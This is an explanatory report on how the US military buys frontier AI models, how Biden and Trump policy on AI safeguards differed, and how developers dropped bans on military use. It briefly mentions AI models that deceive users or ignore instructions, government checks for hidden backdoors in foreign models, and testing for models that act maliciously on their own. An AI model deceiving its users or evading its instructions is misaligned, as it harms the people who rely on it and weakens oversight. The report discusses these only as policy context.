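# Frontier AI Developers and US Defense Since 2024

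## How the US military buys AI and what a pause would mean

The US armed forces buy their most capable AI from a handful of private companies, and nearly all of these purchases are recent. Until January 2024 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, banned "military and warfare" use of its models, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). By July 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI each had an agreement worth up to $200 million to build prototypes for the Department of Defense. On May 1, 2026 the department announced deals to run commercial AI on its secret networks. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) counts seven companies, while The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* lists eight. Anthropic got no deal, after falling out with the department over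 restrictions on military use.

The military's use of generative AI has grown since late 2024. In November 2024, Fortune (2024) described most of it as small projects and tests, many of them for automating tedious office work. By August 31, 2026, models from three competing companies were available through the department's AI portal, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026).

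Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. The main ones here are OpenAI, Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google (Gemini), Meta, and xAI (Grok), which is now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Because these models are general-purpose, the same model that helps a student with an essay can summarize intercepted messages or draft a supply order without a separate military version.

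### Why the armed forces buy AI instead of building it

Companies developed frontier models as commercial products, trained them largely with investors' money, and sold them to the public before selling them to the military. By contrast, the US government paid for the atomic bomb in the 1940s and owned the plants that made its fuel. Private contractors ran some of those plants on the government's behalf, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government a monopoly on the fissile material.

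The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), the Pentagon office that made the 2025 awards, describes its method as a "commercial-first approach". In the July 2025 announcement, CDAO (2025) said its mission is to speed up the department's adoption of AI "from the boardroom to the battlefield". The office's job is to get existing technology into use, and what it can buy depends mostly on what the companies have already chosen to train.

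The companies that sell AI to the military also have much of the expertise. The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* warns that industry leaders are increasingly involved in policy on how the military acquires, tests and oversees technologies in which they have a financial stake.

AI contracts are a very small but fast-growing share of military spending, writes Gledhill in *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe*. President Trump's latest national security request, which the House backed in July 2026, was $1.15 trillion, according to the Associated Press' *House votes for Department of War renaming as part of an annual defense bill* (2026). The four 2025 AI awards total at most $800 million, less than 0.1% of that request.

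### The buyer and its contracts

"The Pentagon" is the usual shorthand for the Department of Defense, which now goes by two names. The White House's executive order of September 5, 2025, *Restoring the United States Department of War* (2025), allows officials to use "Department of War" as a secondary title, but the legal name stays the same until Congress changes it. The House voted for the change on July 22, 2026. In late October, the department's spokesman was still urging Congress to make it law, according to EconoTimes' *Sean Parnell Urges Congress to Put 'Department of War' Name Into Law* (2026).

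Most federal purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a large rulebook of standard terms. The 2025 AI deals instead used other transaction agreements, which are exempt from that rulebook. *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, explains that officials and the company start from a "blank sheet of paper" and negotiate the terms. Their appeal is that firms new to government work can avoid requirements such as setting up a special cost-accounting system. Congress first allowed these agreements in 1989, for research projects at one defense agency. The Pentagon committed $1.8 billion through them in fiscal 2016 and over $18 billion in fiscal 2024. In March 2025, the secretary of defense made them the default for programs on the department's software track.

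The Pentagon usually starts with a prototype. If a company won its prototype agreement in a competition and the prototype succeeds, the Pentagon can award it the production work without another competition. This saves time and favors companies that won early agreements. It also weakens oversight, particularly of what contractors spend. Ten of the 18 weapon programs that GAO examined planned to return to standard contracts for production, and officials cited the lower risk of overpaying as one reason. GAO also found that the Pentagon does not know how many of its prototypes lead to production.

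The headline value of a defense contract is normally a ceiling, the most the government may end up spending. The obligated amount is what the government has legally committed so far, and payment comes later still. The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) lists OpenAI's agreement at $200,000,000, with $1,999,998, or one percent, obligated at signing. Breaking Defense (2025) pointed out that the Pentagon's big technology contracts often spread their headline sums over many years, whereas this one had a completion date of July 2026. But HigherGov, a commercial site that republishes federal contract records, still showed only about $2.0 million obligated in total when the record last changed on March 31, 2026, with the end date pushed back to June 2027.

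OpenAI may well have earned more than that from the military, since other agreements have their own records and public records may omit secret work. Even so, the $200 million ceiling is a poor basis for arguing that Pentagon money is driving AI development. The gap between a contract's ceiling and the money committed can be much larger. The Army once valued an agreement with Microsoft for augmented-reality headsets at up to $21.9 billion, then cut the program back after technical trouble, and had obligated about $1.4 billion by April 2025.

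Before the military can use a purchased model on secret material, the model must also be running on a classified network, a government computer network that is cleared to hold secret information and cut off from the public internet. A developer cannot offer its website there, so somebody has to install the model on approved machines, and the people who maintain it need security clearances.

One way around the problem is an integrator, a company that places someone else's model inside its own software. The important one here is Palantir, a data-analytics firm already approved for classified operations. In November 2024 Anthropic joined with Palantir and Amazon Web Services to bring Claude into secure government environments, as R&D World reported. An intelligence analyst works in Palantir's program, which sends material to Claude and displays the response, so the analyst may never deal with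 Anthropic. Claude spread so widely inside the department because of this arrangement, according to *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), a New York Times explainer. The arrangement also means that replacing a model involves at least two companies, because the integrator has to connect the new model and check that everything built around the old one still works.

### Project Maven and Google's 2018 pledge

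The industry had argued about military work before. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used image-recognition software to pick out vehicles, people and buildings in drone video. Analysts had far more footage than they could watch. Google was one of the suppliers. In spring 2018 several thousand of its employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to pull out, and about a dozen resigned. That June Google told staff it would not renew the contract when it ran out the following year.

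Days later Google published AI principles in which it promised not to build weapons, or other technologies meant mainly to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people". It also ruled out surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. The pledge was narrower than is often assumed, since Google said in the same document that it would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and training. Google dropped the pledge in 2025.

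The protest changed what Google would sell, but Maven continued with other suppliers and grew into the Maven Smart System, which CDAO now lists among the platforms with built-in AI models. The protest did not slow Google's AI research, but the employees had not asked for a slowdown.

### What the Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons requires

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's own rule for weapons that choose their targets. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The directive allows such weapons without requiring a person to approve each shot, but their design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon must also test the weapons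 under realistic conditions and review their legality. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that "appropriate" has never been clearly defined.

The firmest requirement is that three senior officials approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development and again before operational use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering at the first stage and the under secretary for acquisition at the second. The deputy secretary of defense can waive review in cases of urgent military need.

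Some weapons do not need the senior review. These include supervised systems that defend a base or ship by shooting down a sudden wave of incoming missiles, and semi-autonomous weapons, which are defined broadly. Software may find potential targets, rank them and time the shot, and the weapon still counts as semi-autonomous as long as an operator decides which targets to attack. The directive also excludes cyber operations and any system that is not a weapon. A language model that reads intelligence reports and gives an officer a list of suggested targets therefore probably needs no senior review under this rule, however heavily the officer relies on the list.

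The directive is also only department policy, so the department can rewrite it. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill that would put the review process into law and spell out some of what human judgment requires, such as a way for operators to step in and stop a system, and records of how it selected its targets. In the same draft, the committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

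### Limits on use and limits on pace

The directive covers what the military may do with a system. Developers set similar rules through usage policies, which are published lists of what customers may and may not do with their models. When OpenAI announced its Pentagon award in June 2025, it said all uses had to be consistent with its policy. The Pentagon has since moved to remove such conditions. Inside Government Contracts' *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) describes a planned contract clause that would let the military put a model to "any lawful use", even if the developer's policy forbids it.

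Anthropic refused to put Claude on classified networks under a new agreement unless the contract prohibited domestic spying and autonomous weapons. In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by designating the company a supply chain risk. This is a legal finding that a supplier endangers government systems, and it allows the government to exclude the supplier's products. Anthropic's two prohibitions would have limited how the Pentagon used a finished model. They did not restrict the training of new models, which Anthropic continued throughout the dispute.

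A pause is a deliberate, temporary halt to developing more capable models. In the best-known proposal for one, an open letter published in March 2023, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. If every lab had agreed, an army could still have used GPT-4 to choose targets without breaking the pause. In a slowdown, development continues at a deliberately reduced speed, for instance because a rule requires companies to wait some months between generations of models.

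A government could ban all military use of AI while companies kept developing more capable models, or it could pause that development and still let the armed forces use existing models for any purpose.

It is unclear how military ties affect the chances of a pause. The worry is lock-in, where a choice becomes harder to reverse as people build on it. Once military staff have organized their work around these models, and companies have hired people and signed contracts to serve the military, a halt might be harder than it would have been in 2023.

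A pause would affect the Pentagon, the developers and elected officials differently. The Pentagon could keep using every model it already runs, but it would give up the improvements it was counting on, and perhaps its lead if a rival country kept going. Banning a supplier, by contrast, takes away a tool that people are using today, so evidence that the military struggles to remove a model is only weak evidence that it would resist a pause. The developers seem to have little direct revenue at risk, at least on the public figures for OpenAI's 2025 agreement, though they might have more to lose in influence and goodwill. Elected officials would have to defend the decision to voters and to the armed forces.

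The ties could also make a pause easier. The Intercept found that the 2025 contracts commit the companies to brief the Pentagon on how their models perform and how they expect the technology to develop. With that access, the government may be better able to order a pause, and to notice when a company breaks it, than if it had to rely on press releases.

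## How Washington came to treat AI leadership as a security need

Since October 2024, two presidents from opposing parties have argued that falling behind in AI would endanger the country. Officials who believe this are unlikely to order a pause in AI development. The two presidents agreed much less about safeguards, and the difference is clearer in their orders than in their public statements.

### Biden's memorandum and its forbidden uses

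On October 24, 2024, President Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2024), known as NSM-25. *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, a guide by the think tank CSIS, called it by far the most comprehensive policy statement on the subject up to then. Biden argued that most AI progress was happening outside government, and that a government too slow to use it "risks losing ground to strategic competitors". Those competitors might soon spend more on research than American developers could match without government support. Castro (2024), in *National Security Reminds Policymakers What Is at Stake for the United States*, took this as a sign that the administration was serious about the danger of losing a global AI race.

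Much of the memorandum was about developing and adopting AI faster. Biden told three departments, including Defense, to use all available legal authorities to bring foreign AI experts into the country. He told White House staff to simplify permits for data centers and their power supply, and he set up a working group to speed up AI purchases for defense and intelligence.

He also gave the US AI Safety Institute, a testing body in the Department of Commerce, 180 days to test at least two frontier models before their release. The institute was to check whether the models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, act maliciously on their own, or automate the development of other models that could do these things. Developers took part voluntarily. If the institute found a serious danger to the public, it could tell the developer and recommend a remedy, but the memorandum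 gave it no power to delay a release.

The limits on use were in a companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). National security agencies could not use AI to:

- profile, target or track people solely because they had exercised their legal rights
- unlawfully suppress free speech or the right to a lawyer
- unlawfully disadvantage people over traits such as ethnicity, sex or religion
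- infer a person's emotional state, except for a lawful and justified reason
- infer traits such as religion, ethnicity or political identity from biometric data alone
- estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and trained people in charge
- make the final decision on a person's immigration status
- circulate intelligence reports based solely on AI output without a sufficient warning
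- remove the human from actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons

Several of these bans added little. Agencies were already barred from unlawfully suppressing speech, and the casualty rule allowed the practice under certain conditions. The rules on nuclear weapons and immigration were firmer. For a second group of "high-impact" uses, such as labeling someone a suspected terrorist, agencies first had to assess the risks and test the system in realistic conditions. They could not use it unless the benefits meaningfully outweighed the remaining risks. The framework left autonomous weapons to Directive 3000.09.

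None of these rules affected how fast a company could train its next model. Agencies had 180 days to start following the high-impact rules, so the deadline fell in April 2025, under the next president.

### Trump's first order and Vance's speech in Paris

President Trump revoked Biden's main AI order on his first day back in office, January 20, 2025, as CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119* records. Biden had issued the order in October 2023. It used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government direct industry for national defense, to make companies report on their largest training runs.

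Three days later Trump signed *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an order that made it US policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Trump's advisers had to review everything agencies had done under the Biden order, and the agencies then had to suspend, revise or cancel whatever conflicted with the new policy. The budget office had 60 days to rewrite two memoranda on how civilian agencies use and buy AI, and the advisers had 180 days to produce an action plan. Trump listed national security last of three goals, after human flourishing and economic competitiveness, and named no adversary.

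Vice President JD Vance explained the policy to other governments at a summit in Paris on February 11, 2025. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He also said restricting AI's development now would mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations." R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* described this argument about pace as a rejection of earlier efforts to slow or even pause development.

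Vance's four main points were about American technology as the world's standard, light regulation, freedom from ideological bias, and jobs. Later in the speech, he turned to security, accusing authoritarian regimes of stealing AI to strengthen their military intelligence and surveillance, and promising to protect American AI and chips. He conceded that not all concerns about safety "go out the window", a line that *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025) highlighted. The speech contained no orders, but the United States did not sign the summit's joint statement, which more than 60 nations signed (Associated Press, 2025).

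### The Safety Institute's new name and the Action Plan

On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". Yet the administration itself would soon call AI dominance a national security imperative.

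Much of the testing continued under the new name. CAISI kept the voluntary agreements with developers and the work on cyberattacks, biological risks and chemical weapons. Lutnick's list omits "system autonomy", meaning how far a model can act on its own, which Biden had wanted tested, but Lutnick gave the list only as examples. The center gained the job of comparing American systems with those of adversaries and looking for hidden backdoors in foreign models. It must also resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, who welcomed the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission.

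The White House followed in July with *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), under the heading "Winning the Race". Trump opens the plan by calling "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said in a White House release (2025) that "Winning the AI Race is non-negotiable."

The plan is a set of recommendations to agencies. The White House's list of them includes less regulation, faster adoption of AI in the Department of Defense, and research on how to control AI models and understand what happens inside them. The inclusion of this research suggests that the administration still had some interest in safety. The plan also recommends agreements giving the Pentagon priority access to commercial computing power in a national emergency.

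In December 2025 Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. His order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), opens with the claim that AI leadership promotes national and economic security.

### Hegseth's AI strategy

The Pentagon set deadlines for its AI plans in January 2026. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued three memoranda on January 9 and gave a speech three days later, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's guide for contractors, *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). In the Department of War's AI strategy memorandum (2026), he ordered the armed forces to become an "AI-first" fighting force.

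Under the heading "Speed Wins", Hegseth wrote that "Military AI is going to be a race for the foreseeable future". He told the department that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", but he did not estimate either risk. In AI research, alignment means getting a system to do what its designers intend, and a badly aligned model might deceive its users or ignore instructions. Hegseth did not define the word, and elsewhere in the memorandum he used "aligned" to mean that one policy agrees with another, so he may only have meant that offices should not wait until everyone agrees.

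The memorandum is more precise about deployment. CDAO must arrange with suppliers for the latest models to be "deployed within 30 days of public release", and the Pentagon must treat this as a primary criterion when it buys models. Hegseth's reason was that the department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old". The 30 days start at public release, so the rule does not push companies to release models sooner. But it makes a steady supply of new models part of how the Pentagon buys, and a pause would cut off that supply.

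Officials must also weigh risks "as if we were at war". Hegseth wanted to remove "blockers" in many areas, including data sharing, hiring, and testing and certification. A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by statute. Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a budget review. Every contract for AI services had to include "any lawful use" language within 180 days.

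Seven pace-setting projects were each to have a single leader, monthly progress reports and a first demonstration within six months. One, Agent Network, is for AI agents that help with battle decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it. Another, GenAI.mil, offers commercial models to three million military and civilian staff. CDAO was to rank these and other AI projects by "speed and impact".

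### What changed between Biden and Trump

Biden's memorandum, NSM-25, outlasted his main AI order by more than sixteen months. On June 5, 2026, Trump replaced it with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which also cancels NSM-25's "associated guidance", presumably including the framework and its nine forbidden uses. The White House called NSM-25 "an outdated document that burdened American AI adoption with ideological mandates" in an accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

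Even so, both presidents wanted the United States to stay ahead of its rivals, relied on private companies to build the models, and ordered the armed forces to buy them faster. Neither used these documents to limit how capable the models could become.

The safeguards changed much more. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift from "cautious governance first to speed of adoption first". Trump still requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, forbids unlawful surveillance, and holds commanders responsible. But he replaced most of Biden's specific bans with a general duty to obey the law, and the published text has no equivalent of the rule on nuclear decisions. A classified annex was to follow. EPIC, a privacy group, wrote in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the new text "pays lip service"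 to constitutional rights.

Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reads the same memorandum differently, as part of a "more cautious, custodial stance" that also includes an order on AI security from the same week. The two readings are compatible because Trump loosened the rules on what the government may do but tightened its control over its suppliers, for example by ruling that no company may be able to disable a system the military depends on.

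### Does this count as securitization?

*Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by the political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, explains how an ordinary issue becomes a security issue, a process it calls securitization. Somebody with authority must present the issue as an existential threat to something people value, and an audience must accept the claim. This test does not depend on whether the threat is real. Acceptance takes the issue out of ordinary political bargaining and justifies emergency measures that would normally be unacceptable. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde generally preferred to see issues return to normal politics.

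The two presidents, vice president and defense secretary who presented AI leadership as a security need certainly had the authority to do so, but it is harder to find an existential threat in what they said. Biden wrote that ceding the technological edge would "greatly harm American national security", and Trump called dominance an imperative. Neither was claiming that the country would not survive coming second. A congressional commission came closer in November 2024, when it called for a program modeled on the Manhattan Project.

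Washington's responses to the security argument were divided. Hegseth could give orders to the armed forces. Congress provided money, and his memorandum counts on funds from the One Big Beautiful Bill, Trump's 2025 budget law. But while working on that bill, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws, even though the moratorium's supporters had argued that a patchwork of rules would help China. Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded hearings on NSPM-11, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*.

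Some of the measures look exceptional. Hegseth told officials to judge risk by wartime standards in peacetime, and Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws a few months after the Senate had refused to block them. Most of the others are ordinary uses of executive power. A president can cancel a predecessor's order without an emergency, and the Barrier Removal Board cannot override statutes. The clearest use of a defense emergency law came in 2023, when Biden used one to make developers tell the government what they were training. Security arguments can therefore support oversight of AI development as well as speed. The Trump administration also signed an accord on voluntary safety commitments with AI companies in September 2026.

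By the theory's test, the securitization of AI leadership is partial, strong inside the Pentagon but weak in Congress. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde also noticed that in defense, where threats recur, urgency tends to become routine, so nobody has to argue for it each time. The 30-day rule could work this way because it is a buying criterion, which officials will keep applying whether or not they still believe in a race.

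### How far ahead the United States is

The unclassified texts of Hegseth's strategy and NSPM-11 do not name China or include evidence about how fast any rival is moving. Public evidence suggests that the United States leads by some months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, ranked models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google first, second and third on its index. Such rankings cover only released models, so they leave out any that companies or governments have kept private.

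CAISI made its own comparison in September 2025 and found the best American models ahead of DeepSeek's, China's best known, on almost every test. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks. CAISI is not neutral, since its mission includes ensuring US dominance of AI standards, but its result is consistent with the other comparisons.

Sources disagree about how much distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, has helped China keep up. In NSPM-11 Trump told agencies to help companies defend against it, and in September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". Washington sees distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed, according to one unnamed US official cited in the November 2026 Reuters report *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Two people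 familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several.

The evidence on the Chinese military's use of AI is mostly about intentions. *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, draws on thousands of procurement requests that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. It describes broad interest in AI for command decisions, drones and target tracking. In October 2025 Reuters reported on Chinese military tenders that mentioned DeepSeek, and on a combat-support vehicle from the state arms maker Norinco that runs on DeepSeek's model. The Chinese military plainly wants the same things from AI as the Pentagon, but tenders and trade-show vehicles do not show how well its systems work or whether it is fielding them faster.

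### Whether "race" is the right word

One argument for urgency is that models improve so quickly that an army taking two years to approve software will always be using old ones. A few months' delay could matter a great deal when AI can find weaknesses in an opponent's computer systems. Biden also said that technological leadership would let like-minded countries "collectively mitigate the risks of AI misuse and accidents", which implies that a country has to lead in AI to get the safety rules it wants.

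Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, objected to the label in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). Political scientists define an arms race as rivals increasing their military spending or forces at abnormal rates, and military spending on AI was far too small to qualify. Scharre still worried that armed forces afraid of coming second would cut short their testing and field unsafe systems. Hegseth's 30-day rule and his inclusion of testing among the areas to clear of blockers are close to what Scharre feared.

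In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that talk of a race does harm even if nobody is racing, because it makes governments less willing to cooperate and can start a real one. They also argued that a real race would give competitors reason to skimp on safety and might give the winner dangerous power over everyone else.

*The Most Dangerous Fiction* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) challenged the claim that the United States and China are racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. It found little evidence that the Chinese state was in such a race. China's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 supports this finding, since its targets are for spreading AI through the economy. Among Chinese companies, however, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, named superintelligence as a goal in September 2025.

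Part of the disagreement comes from using one word for two contests, one to adopt AI and the other to develop more capable models. Hegseth's memorandum is about adoption, and the Chinese tenders support the view that both armed forces are trying to adopt AI quickly. A pause would interrupt development, but the tenders are weak evidence of a contest to develop more capable models.

The effect of an American pause in AI development would depend on the size of the American lead and on how Chinese developers keep up. If they could maintain their speed without learning from American models, a six-month American halt of the kind proposed in 2023 would use up most of a seven-month lead. If they keep up mainly through distillation, which means training on the outputs of American models, a halt would slow them too and the lead would shrink less. American officials who attribute China's progress to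 distillation are therefore weakening, probably unintentionally, the argument that a pause would hand China the lead.

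## How AI developers dropped their bans on military use

In 2023 OpenAI and Meta prohibited military use of their models, and Google still promised not to build AI for weapons. By the end of April 2026 OpenAI, Google and xAI had all agreed to let the Pentagon use their models for any lawful purpose. The companies rewrote most of their public rules between January 2024 and February 2025, largely before Trump returned to office.

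A company's usage policy can ban military work altogether, allow some military uses and forbid others by name, or allow anything the law permits, which leaves the choice to the government.

Companies have also said little about how they enforce their policies. Stanford University researchers cataloged the policies of ten leading developers in 2023 and found that all ten published their prohibitions, but only three disclosed how they enforced them, according to Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024).

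### OpenAI's rewrite and the Anduril partnership

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "activity that has high risk of physical harm" and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The new version instead prohibited users from using the service "to harm yourself or others". OpenAI kept developing or using weapons as an example of harm but removed the words "military and warfare". It did not announce the change, which The Intercept revealed in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"*.

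OpenAI's explanation changed over the following days. At first the company said it had rewritten the page to make it "clearer" and "more readable". Its spokesperson, Niko Felix, declined to tell The Intercept whether the ban on harm covered all military use. In a later email Felix said OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. On January 16 Anna Makanju, a vice president, said the old "blanket prohibition" had led many people to think OpenAI would not allow work that it approved of. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Is Working With US Military on Cybersecurity Tools* (2024) reported that OpenAI had also held early talks about preventing veteran suicide.

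The new wording allowed much more than those mild examples. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who has studied AI since the 1970s, told The Intercept that OpenAI could now support military operations as long as it stayed out of weapons development, narrowly defined. She thought it would be "disingenuous" to support such operations while claiming to have nothing to do with weapons.

The old ban had not kept the Pentagon from using OpenAI's models. Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban* cites a WIRED report, based on unnamed sources, that the Pentagon was experimenting with them through Microsoft as early as 2023. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, resold OpenAI's software and already had contracts with the armed forces. The Washington Times (2024) reported that there was confusion about whether OpenAI's work with the Department of Defense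 broke the company's rules, and that OpenAI changed them so the work could proceed.

By October 2024 OpenAI was looking for defense customers. Fortune's *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* (2024) described the company as seeking out uses it had forbidden a year earlier. On December 4 OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, which makes drones and military command software. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024), the companies planned to train OpenAI's models on Anduril's data about drone threats so the models could help detect, assess and respond to attacking drones.

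OpenAI still prohibited using its models to develop or use weapons. It called the Anduril work purely defensive, but a system that helps shoot down drones is at least close to being part of a weapon. Suchman had described this kind of gap in the policy eleven months earlier.

### Exceptions at Meta and Anthropic

Meta lets anyone download its Llama models on condition that they follow its use policy. The *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy*, from 2023, banned uses including "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". But on November 4, 2024, Meta announced that US defense agencies and their contractors could use Llama.

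In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (2024), Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, named fourteen partner companies, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. Some of the work was routine, such as Oracle's software for summarizing aircraft maintenance documents. But Scale AI, a company that prepares data for AI training, was adapting Llama for "planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities". Clegg justified the partnerships by arguing that the world would settle on some standard for open models whether or not the United States took part, and that an American standard was better than a Chinese one.

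Meta kept the ban for everyone else, and its *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, from 2025, contains the same words about military use. The ban is hard to enforce because Meta has little control over a model once someone has downloaded it. heise online's *Metas Llama is used for military purposes* summarizes a Reuters report that researchers with close ties to the Chinese military had adapted Llama 2 into a chatbot for analyzing military data. That gave Meta a reasonable argument for its exception, because the ban mainly restrained American contractors, who had to worry about license terms.

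Anthropic had made its first exceptions in June 2024. According to Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government*, "carefully selected" agencies could use Claude for legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis, such as identifying covert influence campaigns or warning of possible military action in time for diplomacy. The bans on disinformation, censorship, malicious cyber operations, and designing or using weapons stayed in place. Anthropic also limited the exceptions to models it rated at level 2 on its scale of AI risk.

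Anthropic's agreement with Palantir and Amazon followed in November 2024, the same week as Meta's announcement, and opened Claude to defense agencies as well. *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts* points out that Meta and Anthropic both relied on contractors to deal with the government's security and purchasing rules. Anthropic's earlier exceptions had changed what customers could ask Claude to do. In June 2025 the company also changed how the model responded, introducing Claude Gov, a set of models for national security agencies that refuse less often when handling classified material.

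In late 2026 Anthropic's *Usage Policy* still prohibited work on weapons, including "targeting, fire control, or engagement", and tracking people without their consent, including for "battlefield management". But Anthropic could agree on different limits with "certain governmental customers" if it judged the safeguards adequate, so readers can learn little from the public policy about what a particular agency was allowed to do with Claude. The two limits that Anthropic refused to give up in 2026, on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, were much narrower than the rules for its ordinary customers.

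### Google's new principles

In 2018, Google listed four kinds of AI it would not build: weapons, abusive surveillance, technologies likely to cause overall harm, and technologies whose purpose went against international law and human rights. It removed the list on February 4, 2025.

The new principles are much more general. In *Responsible AI*, Google promises "bold innovation", responsible development and collaboration. It says its work will stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and that it will assess whether a project's benefits "substantially outweigh potential risks". The 2018 document included a similar test in addition to the outright prohibitions, whereas Google now decides case by case.

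Google's stated reason was the "global competition taking place for AI leadership", in which "democracies should lead". It also said it would consider whether a job needed custom development or relied on widely available general-purpose technology.

Two decisions Google made in 2026 fit that last distinction. In February it dropped out of a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop drone swarms, after an internal ethics review. In April it agreed to supply Gemini for classified work under terms that allow "any lawful government purpose". The Next Web, which reported both decisions, doubted that the distinction between general access and building weapons matters much on a classified network, where Gemini could still end up helping with weapons.

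### The move to "any lawful use"

xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, seems never to have published a ban on military use, so it had nothing to drop. Google and xAI both accepted the Pentagon's "all lawful uses" terms before OpenAI did, and even removed some restrictions built into their models, according to Albergotti (2026), in *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*.

OpenAI accepted the same terms in February 2026 for the Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal. Its leaders had spent months considering whether employees would tolerate the deal. They offered the military the public version of ChatGPT, with its ordinary safeguards, so the model might still refuse some requests that the contract allowed.

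Later that month OpenAI agreed to supply models for classified networks "for all lawful purposes". OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three uses the company would not support: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. OpenAI said it signed because potential adversaries were also adopting AI and the armed forces therefore needed strong models, and because it wanted to calm the conflict between the Pentagon and the AI companies. It said it had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every other developer.

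The table shows where each company stood at three points.

| Company | End of 2023 | Mid-2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | General ban | Allowed, except for weapons and harm | Anything lawful, with three stated limits |
| Meta (Llama only) | General ban | Banned, except for US agencies and contractors | No known change |
| Anthropic | Ban on weapons and some intelligence work | Exceptions for selected agencies | Limits vary by government contract |
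| Google | Allowed, except for weapons and abusive surveillance | No named bans, case-by-case review | Anything lawful |
| xAI | No known ban | No known ban | Anything lawful |

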